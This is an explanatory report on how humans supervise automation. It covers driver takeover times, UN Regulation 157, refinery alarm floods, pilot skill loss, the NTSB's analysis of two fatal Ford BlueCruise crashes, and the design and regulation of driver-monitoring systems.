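A driver with both hands on the wheel and eyes on the road may still not have fully regained control of the car. Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to manual*, studied 37 people driving on a simulated motorway with Level 3 automation. The automation switched off after six minutes in one drive, and after the driver had looked away from the road for ten seconds in another. In both, drivers took about 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their position in the lane, long enough to travel more than a kilometre at 70 mph.

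After the regular switch-off, drivers looked at the centre of the road fairly steadily, but after the other kind, their gaze kept shifting for most of the first minute. Merat and colleagues conclude that people regain control better when they expect the change. That is plausible, but every driver was also looking away when the other kind of switch-off happened, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of surprise from that of distraction.

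The simplified lane example gives one reason steering might be unsteady. At the gain that suits an attentive driver, 2.6 per second, the car becomes unstable if the response takes longer than 1.57/2.6, or 0.6 seconds. A driver who steers with the usual strength while still checking the mirrors and dashboard could take longer than that to respond, and each correction would then make the next swing larger.

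Most of these drivers, though unsteady, would have been safe on an empty road. But drivers often have to take over because the road has become difficult, perhaps at roadworks or in heavy traffic. A driver who has to change lanes within ten seconds of taking over will do so when their control is least steady.

### The UN's ten-second rule

UN Regulation No. 157 turns the time budget into a legal requirement for one kind of Level 3 system, automated lane keeping. The first version, adopted in 2020, covered speeds up to 60 km/h, and a later amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h. When the system reaches the limit of what it can handle, the process is as follows:

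1. The system issues a "transition demand" and keeps driving.
2. If the driver does not respond, it makes the warning more insistent after no more than four seconds.
3. If the driver still has not taken over, it starts a fallback called a minimum risk manoeuvre, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the demand.
4. It turns on the hazard lights and slows the car to a stop, normally at no more than 4 metres per second squared.

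At 70 mph, the car travels 313 metres in ten seconds and another 122 metres while stopping. For an event that the system can foresee, such as the end of the permitted road, the regulation requires the system to issue a takeover demand early enough for the car to stop before reaching it. If the car didn't slow during those ten seconds, the demand would have to come at least 435 metres before the event.

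The slowest driver on the English motorways took 15.41 seconds and would have taken over during the fallback, when the car had slowed to about 22 mph. The slowest simulator driver would have taken over only after the car had stopped. No practical time budget covers every driver, so the fallback is the most valuable part of the rule.

Ten seconds is also longer than the 8.65-second average recommended in the experiments, but much shorter than the 35 to 40 seconds that Merat's drivers needed to settle. The driver sometimes gets less than ten seconds, because the system may start the fallback immediately after a severe failure. If a collision is imminent, the system has to brake or swerve by itself.

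The rule depends on the system detecting that it has reached a limit, so it would not help a driver whose car had failed to detect a vehicle ahead. It also does not apply to Level 2.

### Alarm floods in process plants

Refinery operators may have hours to respond to a fault. They can usually close a valve or shut down a unit quickly, but they spend most of the time working out what is wrong. Even five hours was not enough to prevent the explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994.

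The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, described the sequence in its 1997 report. A thunderstorm disturbed the plant that morning, and lightning started a fire that shut down one unit. Operators kept running the unit that breaks heavy oil into lighter products. A valve at the outlet of one of its vessels had stuck shut, but the control system showed it as open, and liquid kept flowing into the vessel. When the vessel was full, the liquid escaped through the pressure-relief system into pipes leading to the flare, which burns off waste gas. The pipes could not handle so much liquid, and one broke. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded. Twenty-six people suffered minor injuries.

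The operators could have discovered the problem by comparing how much liquid was entering the vessel with how much was leaving, but their displays had no overview that made this easy. The displays showed readings for separate pieces of equipment, and the reading for the valve was wrong.

Alarms made the diagnosis harder. In the last 10.7 minutes before the explosion, two operators received 275 alarms, one every 2.3 seconds. If reading and considering an alarm takes ten seconds, two people working without a pause could have dealt with 128 of them, with no time left to think about what the alarms had in common. HSE found that warnings of the real problem were lost among the rest.

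A flood like this results partly from how engineers design alarms. Each alarm makes sense by itself, since somebody should know if a level is too high. But when one fault disturbs a whole unit, dozens of readings cross their limits together. EEMUA, an association of plant operators, considers up to ten alarms in the ten minutes after a major upset manageable and more than 100 excessive, according to guidance it first published in 1999.

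The operators at Milford Haven were already trying hard to control the plant, so a faster takeover would not have helped them. HSE concluded that the unit should have been shut down. A shutdown requires much less diagnosis than a repair, but it is expensive, and an operator who doesn't yet understand the problem may not feel justified in ordering one.

### Loss of flying skill

Airline pilots usually have more time to take back control than drivers and less than refinery operators. They also take regular simulator tests, which can reveal the skills they lose when the autopilot does most of the flying.

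In a 2014 study, Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' hand-flying and instrument scanning were mostly intact, even though many said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks: keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding what to do next on the route, and recognising that an instrument had failed.

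Two larger studies found that physical skill suffers too. Matthew Ebbatson and colleagues tested 66 airline pilots in 2010 and found that their hand-flying skill was related to how much they had flown by hand recently. In 2016, Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann reported on 126 randomly selected pilots who flew a landing approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, strayed further from the correct path than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience did.

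These results are compatible, because a pilot can become less precise and still fly acceptably, and a study of 16 pilots is too small to detect a modest decline. Neither of the larger studies shows that the autopilot alone was responsible, because long-haul pilots also make fewer landings of any kind. Bainbridge's claim that experts become novices again looks too strong for hand-flying, at least among pilots who learned to fly by hand before relying on automation.

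It may be truer of the mental skills. Casner's pilots did better at these if they had stayed engaged with the flight while the automation was on than if their thoughts had wandered. Practising the landing by hand would not necessarily improve these skills, because a pilot can control an aircraft very well without knowing where it is.

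## How did oversight fail in two fatal hands-free crashes?

Two fatal crashes in early 2024 involved 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-Es with BlueCruise in hands-free mode. Both cars hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph. Neither driver braked or steered before impact, so there was no takeover for researchers to time. The NTSB investigated the crashes together, using data the cars had recorded about their own systems and where the drivers were looking.

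### San Antonio

At 9:48 p.m. on 24 February 2024, a 44-year-old man was driving a Ford home to Houston on Interstate 10. A Honda CR-V was stopped in the centre lane, and investigators could not establish why. Its driver's blood alcohol was about four times the level at which Texas presumes a driver to be drunk. The Ford hit the Honda at 74.7 mph, and the Honda's driver died.

The road was straight and lit, with little traffic, and the Honda was visible from 1,300 feet (396 metres) away. The Ford took about 12 seconds to cover that distance. Stopping in time would have required hard braking over the last 80 metres, at the 7 metres per second squared used in earlier examples, so the driver had about 9.5 seconds to start braking. A woman driving ahead of him, in a car without cruise control, changed lanes in time to avoid the same Honda.

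Adaptive cruise control was one of several systems in the Ford that might have made up for an inattentive driver, but above 65 mph it does not slow for stationary vehicles. The Ford was travelling at nearly 75 mph, so the system would have held that speed even if the sensors had detected the Honda perfectly.

Automatic emergency braking works at any speed above 3 mph, but it requires more certainty. It combines camera and radar data into a confidence rating from 0 to 5 and brakes only at 5. It was switched on but never requested braking. Nobody knows whether the sensors detected the Honda, because the module meant to store this information recorded nothing about the crash.

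That left the driver monitoring system, which gives an alert if the driver looks away from the road for five seconds without a break. A 0.2-second look at the road resets the timer. A driver could therefore look at a screen for 4.8 seconds, glance up for 0.2 seconds and repeat this indefinitely without getting an alert, with their eyes off the road 96% of the time.

The system alerted the San Antonio driver twice, 29 and 8 seconds before impact. At the second alert, he still had more than five seconds to start braking. But the alert only prompted him to look at the road and didn't warn him that there was a stationary car on it. Three seconds later, he was looking at the central screen, which showed directions to a charging station.

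| Seconds before impact | Where the driver looked | Distance to the Honda at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 to 3.6 | Screen | 167 m |
| 3.6 to 3.2 | Road | 120 m |
| 3.2 to 1.6 | Screen | 107 m |
| 1.6 to 1.2 | Road | 53 m |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | Screen | 40 m |
| 0.2 to 0 | Road | 7 m |

He looked at the road for a total of one second, never for more than 0.4 seconds at a time. (Another passage in the NTSB's report gives the total as 0.4 seconds, which doesn't fit this breakdown.) Each glance reset the timer. Throughout the five seconds, the system rated him attentive with medium to high confidence and gave no further alert.

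Only the glance at 120 metres came early enough for him to stop. The main sign that the Honda was stationary would have been its increasing apparent size. At a constant speed, an object's apparent width is inversely proportional to the time left before reaching it, so the Honda looked an eighth wider by the end of that glance (3.6/3.2 = 1.125). A car 1.75 metres wide would have gone from 0.83 to 0.94 degrees.

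People can recognise a hazard in less than half a second if they expect one, but drivers on a quiet motorway don't expect one. The NTSB cites laboratory trials by Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022) in which only 1% of the road scenes contained a hazard. After a brief view, participants missed sudden, obvious hazards 57% of the time.

The driver later told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention to the road. He may have believed this because he had looked up three times in five seconds.

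### Why the car ignores stationary vehicles above 65 mph

Ford's reason for the 65 mph rule is to avoid false braking. Radar measures the speed of moving objects well, but bridges and signs also reflect it, and they are as stationary as a broken-down car. A car traveling at 75 mph that suddenly slows for a bridge may cause a crash behind it.

The problem gets worse with speed because the car has to respond to obstacles from further away. To stop at a comfortable deceleration of 3 metres per second squared, it must start slowing 67 metres from the obstacle at 45 mph and 187 metres away at 75 mph. Ford told the NTSB that its sensors are more likely to select the wrong target at long range.

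Stationary vehicles are also rare. Suppose a car passes 1,000 bridges and signs for every stationary vehicle in its lane, and mistakes 1% of those bridges and signs for vehicles. It would brake wrongly ten times for every time it braked correctly.

This is a good argument against braking on weak evidence, but it does not justify requiring no more of the driver above 65 mph than below it. Hands-free mode continued up to 80 mph with the same driver monitoring and the same five-second timer. At 75 mph, the car travels 168 metres in five seconds.

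### Philadelphia

Eight days after the San Antonio crash, at 3:16 a.m. on 3 March, a 23-year-old woman was driving a Ford north through a work zone on Interstate 95. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Ford hit the Elantra at 72.4 mph, where the limit was 45 mph. The crash killed the Prius driver, who was standing in the road, and the Elantra driver, who was getting out of his car.

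Speed made this crash harder for both the driver and the car to avoid. On that curve, the Elantra would have come into view about 524 feet (160 metres) away. At 72.4 mph, this left 2.6 seconds to start braking hard enough to stop, compared with 6.5 seconds at 45 mph.

The driver may have had even less time. The driver of a Hyundai Genesis just ahead of her swerved around the stopped cars, lost control and hit the barriers. The Genesis may have blocked her view of the Elantra until late, but the Ford's module stored only the last two seconds before the crash, so investigators could not tell when the Genesis had moved out of the way.

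The Ford had a function that adjusts the cruising speed to the posted limit. BlueCruise does not require drivers to use it, and the NTSB inferred from the car's speed that the function was off. Drivers can also set it to allow up to 20 mph over the limit, so even with the function on, the car could have driven through the work zone at 65 mph.

The recorded data show that the sensors did not register the stationary Elantra until 0.4 seconds before impact, when it was 15 metres away, and then with a confidence of 0 out of 5. The car requested a collision warning only in the last 0.2 seconds. Removing the 65 mph rule would have made no difference in this crash, because cruise control cannot slow for a vehicle that the sensors have not detected. Driving at the posted limit of 45 mph might have helped. The same model had performed well in braking tests at up to about 50 mph, and the NTSB concluded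 that its warning and braking systems would have been more likely to help at the posted limit.

The NTSB estimated from a hospital blood test that the driver's blood alcohol was 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre at the time of the crash, about twice Pennsylvania's legal limit. Another test found cannabis. Twenty-six seconds before the crash, she received an alert for looking away, but the monitoring system classified her as looking at the road for the last five seconds.

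However, a cabin photograph taken two seconds before impact shows her facing forward and holding a dark, rectangular object at the top of the steering wheel. Her phone records rule out a call or text message at that moment, but they would not show whether she was using an app.

Investigators later put another driver in the same position in a parked Mach-E and asked him to look at a phone held above the wheel. Whether he held it upright or sideways, the system classified him as looking through the windscreen. The camera could estimate the direction of his gaze but could not detect the phone in his line of sight. The test used only one driver, who was three inches taller than the woman in the crash, so it shows only that she could have used a phone without triggering an alert.

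### How the NTSB divided the blame

The NTSB distinguishes a crash's probable cause from factors that contributed to it.

| | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|
| Probable cause | The driver's distraction, likely by the navigation screen, stemming from over-reliance on the automation | The driver's impairment by alcohol, perhaps worsened by cannabis, and distraction, likely by a phone, stemming from over-reliance on the automation and misuse of it |
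| Contributing factors | The car's inability to detect and respond to the Honda; the Honda's position in the lane, perhaps because its driver was drunk | Driving about 27 mph over the limit; Ford's failure to integrate speed control properly with BlueCruise |

It also found deficiencies in the design of BlueCruise, some of which played no part in these crashes:

- Brief glances at the road reset the distraction timer.
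- The monitoring system cannot distinguish the road from an object held in front of it.
- Drivers can turn off automatic emergency braking while using BlueCruise, although neither of these drivers had.
- Drivers can leave the speed-limit function off, or set it to allow 20 mph over the limit.
- Hands-free mode remains available in work zones with reduced speed limits.

The NTSB did not list the monitoring system as a contributing factor in either crash, which may be too lenient in the San Antonio case. The driver there had looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, and Europe's car-safety ratings already call for a warning when glances away total 10 seconds in 30. But he had looked back at the screen within three seconds of the last alert, so another alert might not have held his attention for long either.

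Over-reliance is harder to establish than distraction. A driver looking for a charging station might study the screen in any car, and investigators had no record of how this man drove without automation. The evidence for over-reliance is how little he looked at the road, even after two alerts. Lane centring also let him look so little at the road, since a car without it would probably have started to leave its lane.

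None of the report's 20 findings mentions the 65 mph rule.

### What Ford and the regulator could learn

A manufacturer also oversees its automation, by finding out where it fails and changing the design. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, when the driver wrote about it on an owners' forum. It learned of the Philadelphia crash from the NTSB a month after it happened. Ford's cars sent back data on BlueCruise, but not on whether the airbags had gone off.

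US carmakers must report serious crashes involving Level 2 systems to NHTSA, but only once they know about them. From July 2021 to December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 incidents and Ford reported 35. Tesla learned of 83% of its incidents through data sent by its cars, so much of the difference may reflect how the companies find out about crashes, and the counts are not evidence of which system is safer.

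In its own investigation of BlueCruise, NHTSA used Ford's records and owners' complaints as well as the mandatory reports, and identified 32 crashes and 2,004 reports that did not involve a crash. These totals include reports about other Fords examined for comparison, so they are not a count of BlueCruise failures alone.

### Recommendations and responses

In letters dated 14 April 2026, the NTSB (2026) made six new recommendations. It asked Ford to:

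- improve driver monitoring in new cars, so that it warns about short distractions that add up, distinguishes the road from a phone and gives alerts soon enough to limit the time drivers spend looking away;
- keep automatic emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use, and allow less speeding, depending on traffic, the road and what the system can handle.

It asked NHTSA to require three things of all new cars with Level 2 systems:

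- driver monitoring that meets the same standard;
- automatic notification of the manufacturer after a serious crash;
- a record of whether the automation was available and engaged, what alerts it gave and what faults it had.

The NTSB asked the Department of Transportation to write guidelines for manufacturers. These would cover which safety systems must work together, how to keep drivers engaged, how to reduce complacency and misuse, and how fast a car should go with the automation on. It also repeated an earlier request that NHTSA require alcohol detection in all new vehicles.

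The letters requested replies within 90 days, by 13 July. Ford had already responded publicly on the day of the NTSB's hearing in March. According to David Shepardson of Reuters, Ford pointed out that one of the drivers was drunk and said it would take the recommendations "under serious consideration". NHTSA, which had three open investigations into BlueCruise, said it would review the recommendations. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said both crashes would still have happened with Ford's updated version of the system.

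A separate US rule should improve emergency braking. From September 2029, most new cars must avoid a stationary vehicle at up to 62 mph, including at night, and must at least apply the brakes at up to about 90 mph. The NTSB calculates that a car travelling at 74 mph would hit a stationary vehicle at about 39 mph if it started braking at the distance needed to stop from 62 mph. It cites research that puts the risk of serious or fatal injury at 76% for an impact at 74 mph and below 1% at 39 mph. But the rule does not specify how much a car must slow down when travelling faster than 62 mph, so the benefit could be smaller.

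### What the drivers could have known

Cruise control had a limit, and Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect emergency braking to respond to a stationary vehicle at these speeds at night. The driver was therefore the only dependable defence in a situation that Ford knew the automation handled badly, and the car gave the driver no warning of this.

The owner's manual tells drivers to keep their eyes on the road at all times, and warns that cruise control is not a collision avoidance system and that the car may have trouble detecting unlit vehicles at night. But it also says emergency braking can detect stationary vehicles up to the car's top speed, and it does not mention the 65 mph rule. A careful reader could have come away more confident in the car than Ford was.

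The NTSB concluded that unfamiliarity with the system was not a factor in either crash. The San Antonio driver had bought his car new and driven it nearly 12,000 miles. But stationary vehicles are rare in motorway lanes, so a driver can become familiar with BlueCruise without learning how it responds to one. Investigators could not determine how much experience the Philadelphia driver had, so the conclusion is hard to support for that crash.

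Adding a sentence to the manual would probably not be enough. Homendy said in *Opening Remarks on the Fatal Crashes* that she avoids lane centring in her own car because she knows she will get distracted. A driver as drunk as the one in Philadelphia might not respond to any warning.

It would be better to require hands on the wheel at the speed where the automation starts to do less. BlueCruise already ends hands-free mode at 80 mph, and Ford could lower that threshold to 65 mph. The Swedish track experiment showed that hands on the wheel do not guarantee attention, but the driver would at least know that something had changed.

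## Can monitoring and alerts keep a driver ready to intervene?

A rule that drivers must keep their hands on the wheel or their eyes on the road works only if the car can check that they are doing so. Cars measure things that usually accompany readiness to intervene, such as a hand on the wheel, because no sensor measures readiness itself. They alert the driver when these signs are missing, but a driver can learn to satisfy the sensor without becoming any readier.

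### What the sensors measure

Many cars have a torque sensor, which measures how hard the driver is twisting the steering wheel. It can't detect a hand that rests on the wheel without moving it. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) followed 14 people who each drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. The car's Level 2 system, Autopilot, relied on torque alone at the time. In about half of the alerts where the video was clear enough to tell, the driver already had at least one hand on the wheel.

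Drivers stopped 126 alerts by applying torque to the steering wheel with a knee or another part of the body instead of a hand. The car also accepted a turn of a scroll wheel as a sign of attention.

Other cars have a touch-sensitive steering wheel, which electrically detects skin against its rim. It can detect a hand that is not moving, but a light touch registers as well as a firm grip. A driver can also keep one hand on the wheel while holding a phone in the other.

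A camera facing the driver provides more information. Software locates the face, estimates the direction of the head, and uses pupil position to estimate where the eyes are looking. It then assigns that direction to a zone, such as the windscreen, a mirror or the central screen. The *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) from Euro NCAP, Europe's main car-safety rating programme, distinguishes two ways of looking away. An "owl" driver turns the whole head, while a "lizard" driver moves mostly the eyes. A camera that tracks only the head will miss a lizard driver reading a message in their lap.

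The same camera can measure how far the eyelids are open. Euro NCAP treats a closure of one to two seconds as a microsleep and one of three seconds or more as sleep. The software has to time the closure because a single image can mislead. Ford's camera photographed the San Antonio driver two seconds before the crash, and the NTSB describes one eye as apparently closed and the other as partly open, but the gaze data for the same moment indicate that he was looking at the central screen.

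Cameras can also fail to capture the driver's eyes. Mueller and colleagues could not determine where drivers were looking in about a third of the alerts because of sunglasses, darkness and other obstacles, even though trained staff studied the video frame by frame. The Euro NCAP protocol requires monitoring to work through lightly tinted glasses. If very dark sunglasses or a hat stops it from working, the car only has to notify the driver within ten seconds.

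Even perfect gaze tracking would not show what a driver is thinking about. The UN Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which sets requirements for Level 2 systems, acknowledges that monitoring cannot directly assess "cognitive disengagement". Trent Victor and two colleagues found in 2005 that drivers doing a listening task looked at the centre of the road more than usual, so a monitoring system may rate a driver who is lost in thought as especially attentive. Some drivers on the Swedish test track crashed even though they were watching the road.

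### Two ways to turn glances into alerts

Monitoring software also needs a rule for when looks away from the road count as distraction. The simplest is a five-second timer like Ford's, which resets whenever the driver looks back at the road.

Another design uses a time buffer. It might hold two seconds when full, drain by one second for each second the driver looks away, and refill at the same rate while the driver looks at the road. The car alerts the driver when the buffer is empty.

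Suppose a driver looks at a phone for 1.5 seconds, glances at the road for 0.2 seconds, and keeps repeating this.

| Time | What the driver does | Timer | Buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Looks away | 0 s | 2.0 s |
| 1.5 s | Looks at the road | 1.5 s, then resets | 0.5 s |
| 1.7 s | Looks away again | 0 s | 0.7 s |
| 2.4 s | Is still looking away | 0.7 s | Empty, so the car gives an alert |

Suppose a driver alternates between looking at a phone for 1.5 seconds and glancing at the road for 0.2 seconds. If a timer resets at every glance at the road, it never gets past 1.5 seconds, and the driver could spend 88% of the trip looking at the phone without an alert. A 2-second buffer that drains while the driver looks away, and refills at the same rate while the driver watches the road, would empty after 2.4 seconds because each glance restores only 0.2 seconds.

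Drivers can get around the buffer too. If each look away lasts *a* seconds and each look at the road lasts *r* seconds, the buffer loses *a* − *r* seconds per cycle. It never empties if *a* is under two seconds and *r* is at least as long as *a*. A driver could therefore alternate one second looking at the phone with one second looking at the road, and watch the road only half the time without emptying the buffer.

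Slower refilling makes this harder. If the buffer refills at ρ seconds per second, a driver can look away for at most ρ/(1 + ρ) of the time without eventually emptying it. That share is a half when ρ is 1 and a third when ρ is 0.5.

But a stricter buffer also gives more alerts to drivers who are doing nothing wrong. Before changing lanes, a careful driver might look in the mirror for 1 second, ahead for 0.3 seconds and over the shoulder for 1.3 seconds. These glances empty even the original buffer, so the alert sounds at the end of a safety check. AttenD, a buffer algorithm by the Swedish researchers Katja Kircher and Christer Ahlström, reduces this problem by waiting a second before draining the buffer when the driver looks in a mirror.

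The evidence on glance length supports a limit closer to two seconds than to five. The NTSB cites a simulator study by Horrey and Wickens (2007) in which a hazard appeared about 2.5 seconds ahead, just after the driver had looked back at the road. After looking away for more than 1.6 seconds, drivers took 2 seconds on average to respond and crashed more often. After looking away for less than 1.1 seconds, they took 1.5 seconds and never crashed. The participants were driving manually, so drivers supervising automation might do worse.

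Even the buffer might have been too slow in San Antonio. If it had been full five seconds before impact, it would have emptied with 2.2 seconds left, when the car was already too close to stop.

### False alarms and annoyance

Most drivers are paying enough attention most of the time, so even a fairly accurate monitor can give more false alerts than correct ones. Suppose an hour's drive is divided into 360 ten-second periods, and the driver is dangerously distracted in 1% of them. The monitor catches 90% of the distracted periods and wrongly gives an alert in 5% of the others. The driver then gets about three correct alerts and 18 false ones, and so has good reason to dismiss the next alert.

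The Tesla drivers received 3,858 alerts in 12,161 miles, or about one every three minutes at 60 mph. In the first week, drivers already had a hand on the wheel when 80% of the alerts began. Drivers learn from such alerts that holding the wheel is not enough and that they must also nudge it. David Harkey, the institute's president, argues similarly in IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) that if a system trains people to think that "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds", they will do exactly that.

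Some needless alerts occur because the monitor doesn't account for what is happening outside the car. For example, glancing at a phone at a red light does little harm until the light changes. In *TriDrive*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) combined the driver's movements with the car's motion and a view of the road. They tested the system on moments from manual driving that people had labelled as deserving a warning or not. Given one moment of each kind, it ranked the deserving one higher 72.5% of the time, compared with 56.3% for a model trained to imitate openpilot's driver monitoring and 50% for guessing. This is a clear improvement, but the system is still far from reliable.

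Fourteen drivers then compared the new system with openpilot's own monitoring on the road. They rated the new system's warnings as more appropriate and better timed, but more annoying. The test was short, with an average of 36 minutes of recording per driver, and the ratings are opinions rather than measurements of attention. Even a correct alert can be annoying, because it interrupts something the driver wants to do.

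Annoyance can make drivers look for ways around the monitoring. One Tesla owner told The Wall Street Journal, in an interview quoted by Quartz, that a software update had turned Autopilot into "a constant nag". He said he got an alert if he looked briefly at a side mirror or changed the radio station.

Under Euro NCAP's protocol, driver monitoring must be on at the start of every trip. A single quick press must not disable it, and the driver must not be able to adjust its sensitivity. For long looks at mirrors or instruments, carmakers earn points for making the collision-avoidance and lane-support systems more sensitive, but not for issuing a warning. This lets the car compensate silently.

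### What drivers learn from alerts

The Tesla study is the most detailed record of how people respond to alerts over time. None of the 14 drivers had used partial automation before, and each got half an hour of instruction in the parked car and an hour of training on the road. If Autopilot detected too little torque, its alerts went through up to four stages:

1. An icon of grey hands, a written instruction and a flashing blue light appeared on the central screen, without any sound, for up to about 15 seconds.
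2. The hands turned red, the light flashed faster and the car sounded one short tone.
3. The car sounded two short tones.
4. The car sounded a continuous tone, slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

The system sometimes skipped stages, but when the first stage ran in full, a driver looking at a phone at 70 mph could travel 470 metres before hearing anything.

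Of the 3,858 alerts, 3,786 ended at the first stage. The table compares the first and last weeks.

| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts that ended at the first stage, per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Alerts that escalated, per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Average length of a first-stage alert | 3.45 s | 3.08 s |
| Average time to put a hand back on the wheel | 2.77 s | 2.81 s |
| Alerts that began with a hand already on the wheel | 80% | 43% |
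| Lockouts | 9 | 1 |

Drivers triggered more alerts but let fewer of them escalate. They also ended the alerts sooner, although drivers with both hands off the wheel took just as long to put a hand back. The faster responses probably came from drivers who already had a hand on the wheel and had learned to nudge it promptly. After an alert ended, drivers who let go of the wheel did so about a second sooner in week 4 than in week 1.

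Over the month, the share of time drivers spent with both hands off the wheel around first-stage alerts rose by 33 percentage points, and the share they spent looking down or over the shoulder rose by 9 points. Mueller and colleagues conclude that drivers had discovered "windows of opportunity", periods when they could do something else as long as they responded to the next alert. This conclusion fits the data well, but the researchers analysed video only from ten seconds before each alert to ten seconds after it, so they could not show how much attention changed over whole trips.

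The alerts also took drivers' eyes off the road. Before a first-stage alert, drivers spent 77% of the time looking at the road or mirrors and 12% looking at the central screen. During the alert, the shares were 56% and 32%. Many drivers were presumably reading the instruction. A vibration in the steering wheel could prompt the same response without making drivers look away.

Lockouts fell from nine in the first week to four, two and then one. Mueller and colleagues take this as evidence that lockouts deter misuse, which is plausible. They cite earlier research in which regular users found attention reminders only mildly annoying but disliked lockouts much more. But one driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts, and no comparison group drove without lockouts, so the fall may mostly reflect one person getting used to the car.

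Confusion may also have caused some lockouts. In eight of the nine lockouts with usable video, the driver already had a hand on the wheel when the first alert began, and may have thought that was enough. Three drivers tried to turn Autopilot back on during the same trip, two of them within two seconds of a lockout, which suggests they missed or misunderstood the message.

Better reminders do not necessarily make drivers less distracted. In the three-group Volvo trial, the group that was distracted from the start used the system after software updates to both its lane centring and its attention reminders. According to IIHS, these drivers were distracted for more than 30% of the time they used the system. The researchers could not tell whether the updates had any effect, and they had also started recruiting people who drove more on highways.

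Escalating alerts change what drivers do with their hands. Neither study tested whether the alerts help drivers respond to a hazard, which is their purpose. Mueller and colleagues suggest that alerts could start earlier, escalate faster and adapt to how often a driver has triggered them, but these ideas still need testing.

### Tesla's 2023 recall

NHTSA investigated Autopilot and found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part. On 12 December 2023, Tesla filed a recall of about two million US cars on the grounds that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". The remedy was a software update with five parts, listed in NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024).

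| Problem | Change |
|---|---|
| Drivers think the car is still steering when it isn't | An optional setting that makes an accidental steering override end speed control too, so that the car slows noticeably |
| Drivers use Autopilot off the highway | Stricter attention requirements when approaching traffic controls |
| Drivers stop paying attention as soon as Autopilot is on | More monitoring just after activation |
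| Drivers stop paying attention later in the trip | A one-week suspension after three or five forced disengagements, depending on whether a cabin camera is available |
| Drivers miss the alerts | Larger text, higher on the screen, in the Model 3 and Model Y |

The first change addresses the same mismatch as the tone in the lane-centring example.

Nearly every recalled car has the update. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) puts the number at 2,007,492 out of 2,031,220, or 98.8%.

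The update's effect on crashes is much less clear. In April 2024, NHTSA opened a new investigation into the remedy, having already counted 20 crashes in updated cars (*Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness*, 2024). In nine, the car hit something in its path, and in six it lost grip on the road. In the other five, the driver had accidentally overridden the steering, a problem the first change was supposed to address. But that change was off by default in recalled cars, and drivers could switch it on or off even while driving. NHTSA's testers also found that with the cabin camera blocked, the warnings started no earlier than before the update.

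The 20 crashes do not show that the recall failed, since an update that halved the crash rate would still leave many crashes. Measuring the effect requires the number of miles driven with Autopilot before and after the update. NHTSA asked Tesla for those figures, along with counts of warnings and suspensions, but it does not appear to have published a conclusion. Even with good data, the comparison would be difficult because Tesla was making other changes to Autopilot at the same time, including an update meant to reduce crashes caused by hydroplaning.

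### Safety ratings

IIHS began rating the safeguards in partial automation in March 2024. According to CollisionWeek (2024), IIHS rated one of the first 14 systems acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor. The core principle of its test protocol is that a system must ensure drivers have their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel or ready to grab it.

In IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*, Harkey said that in each category at least one system performed well, so the fixes were already available. The two Tesla systems ran software from before the recall. Other carmakers were also updating their systems, so these first results may no longer describe the cars on sale.

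Euro NCAP's 2026 protocol awards up to 25 points for driver monitoring, including 15 for detecting distraction. The car must recognise a single look away lasting three to four seconds. It must also recognise repeated glances that add up to ten seconds within any 30-second period, although carmakers may propose another way of detecting these.

In the phone example, the driver repeatedly looks away for 1.5 seconds and then at the road for 0.2 seconds. Six cycles take 10.2 seconds and include 9 seconds of looking away. The time spent looking away reaches ten seconds one second later, so a car using this rule would warn the driver after 11.2 seconds. This is much slower than the two-second buffer, but the rule allows less distraction in the long run, since a driver can look away for at most a third of the time without triggering it.

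The protocol has two gaps. To earn the most points for phone detection, a car must recognise a phone held in front of the windscreen to the left or right of the driver's central view, but it need not recognise one held straight ahead, as in the NTSB's test of the parked Mach-E. The protocol also lets a car stop giving distraction warnings for the rest of the trip once the driver has acknowledged the first one, provided the car makes its collision-avoidance systems more sensitive. This reduces annoyance, but it also removes the warnings for a driver who has just shown that they need them.

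### Legal requirements

European Union law requires a distraction warning whether or not a car has partial automation. The rule, Delegated Regulation 2023/2590, has applied to new car models since July 2024 and was due to cover all new cars from July 2026. At 50 km/h or more, the car must warn a driver who has looked down for 3.5 seconds. At lower speeds, it may wait 6 seconds. In March 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted a text based on the EU rule, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks such rules.

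UN Regulation 171, which covers Level 2 systems, has been in force since 22 September 2024. It requires the car to check that the driver's hands are on the wheel, their eyes are on the road, or both. If the driver does not respond to warnings, the car must stop. The regulation also states that drivers may supervise a system less as it improves, and it bars manufacturers from marketing a system under terms that national authorities have deemed misleading.

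China's first mandatory safety standard for combined steering and speed assistance takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Caixin's *China Sets Safety Requirements for Assisted Driving* (2026). Gasgoo's *China issues safety requirements for combined ADAS systems in intelligent connected vehicles* reports that 70% of new passenger cars in China now have such systems. The standard sets separate requirements for systems that stay in one lane, change lanes or follow a navigation route, and includes rules on user training. A draft described by Gasgoo required cars to monitor continuously whether drivers had their hands on the wheel and eyes on the road, and to give escalating warnings if they didn't.

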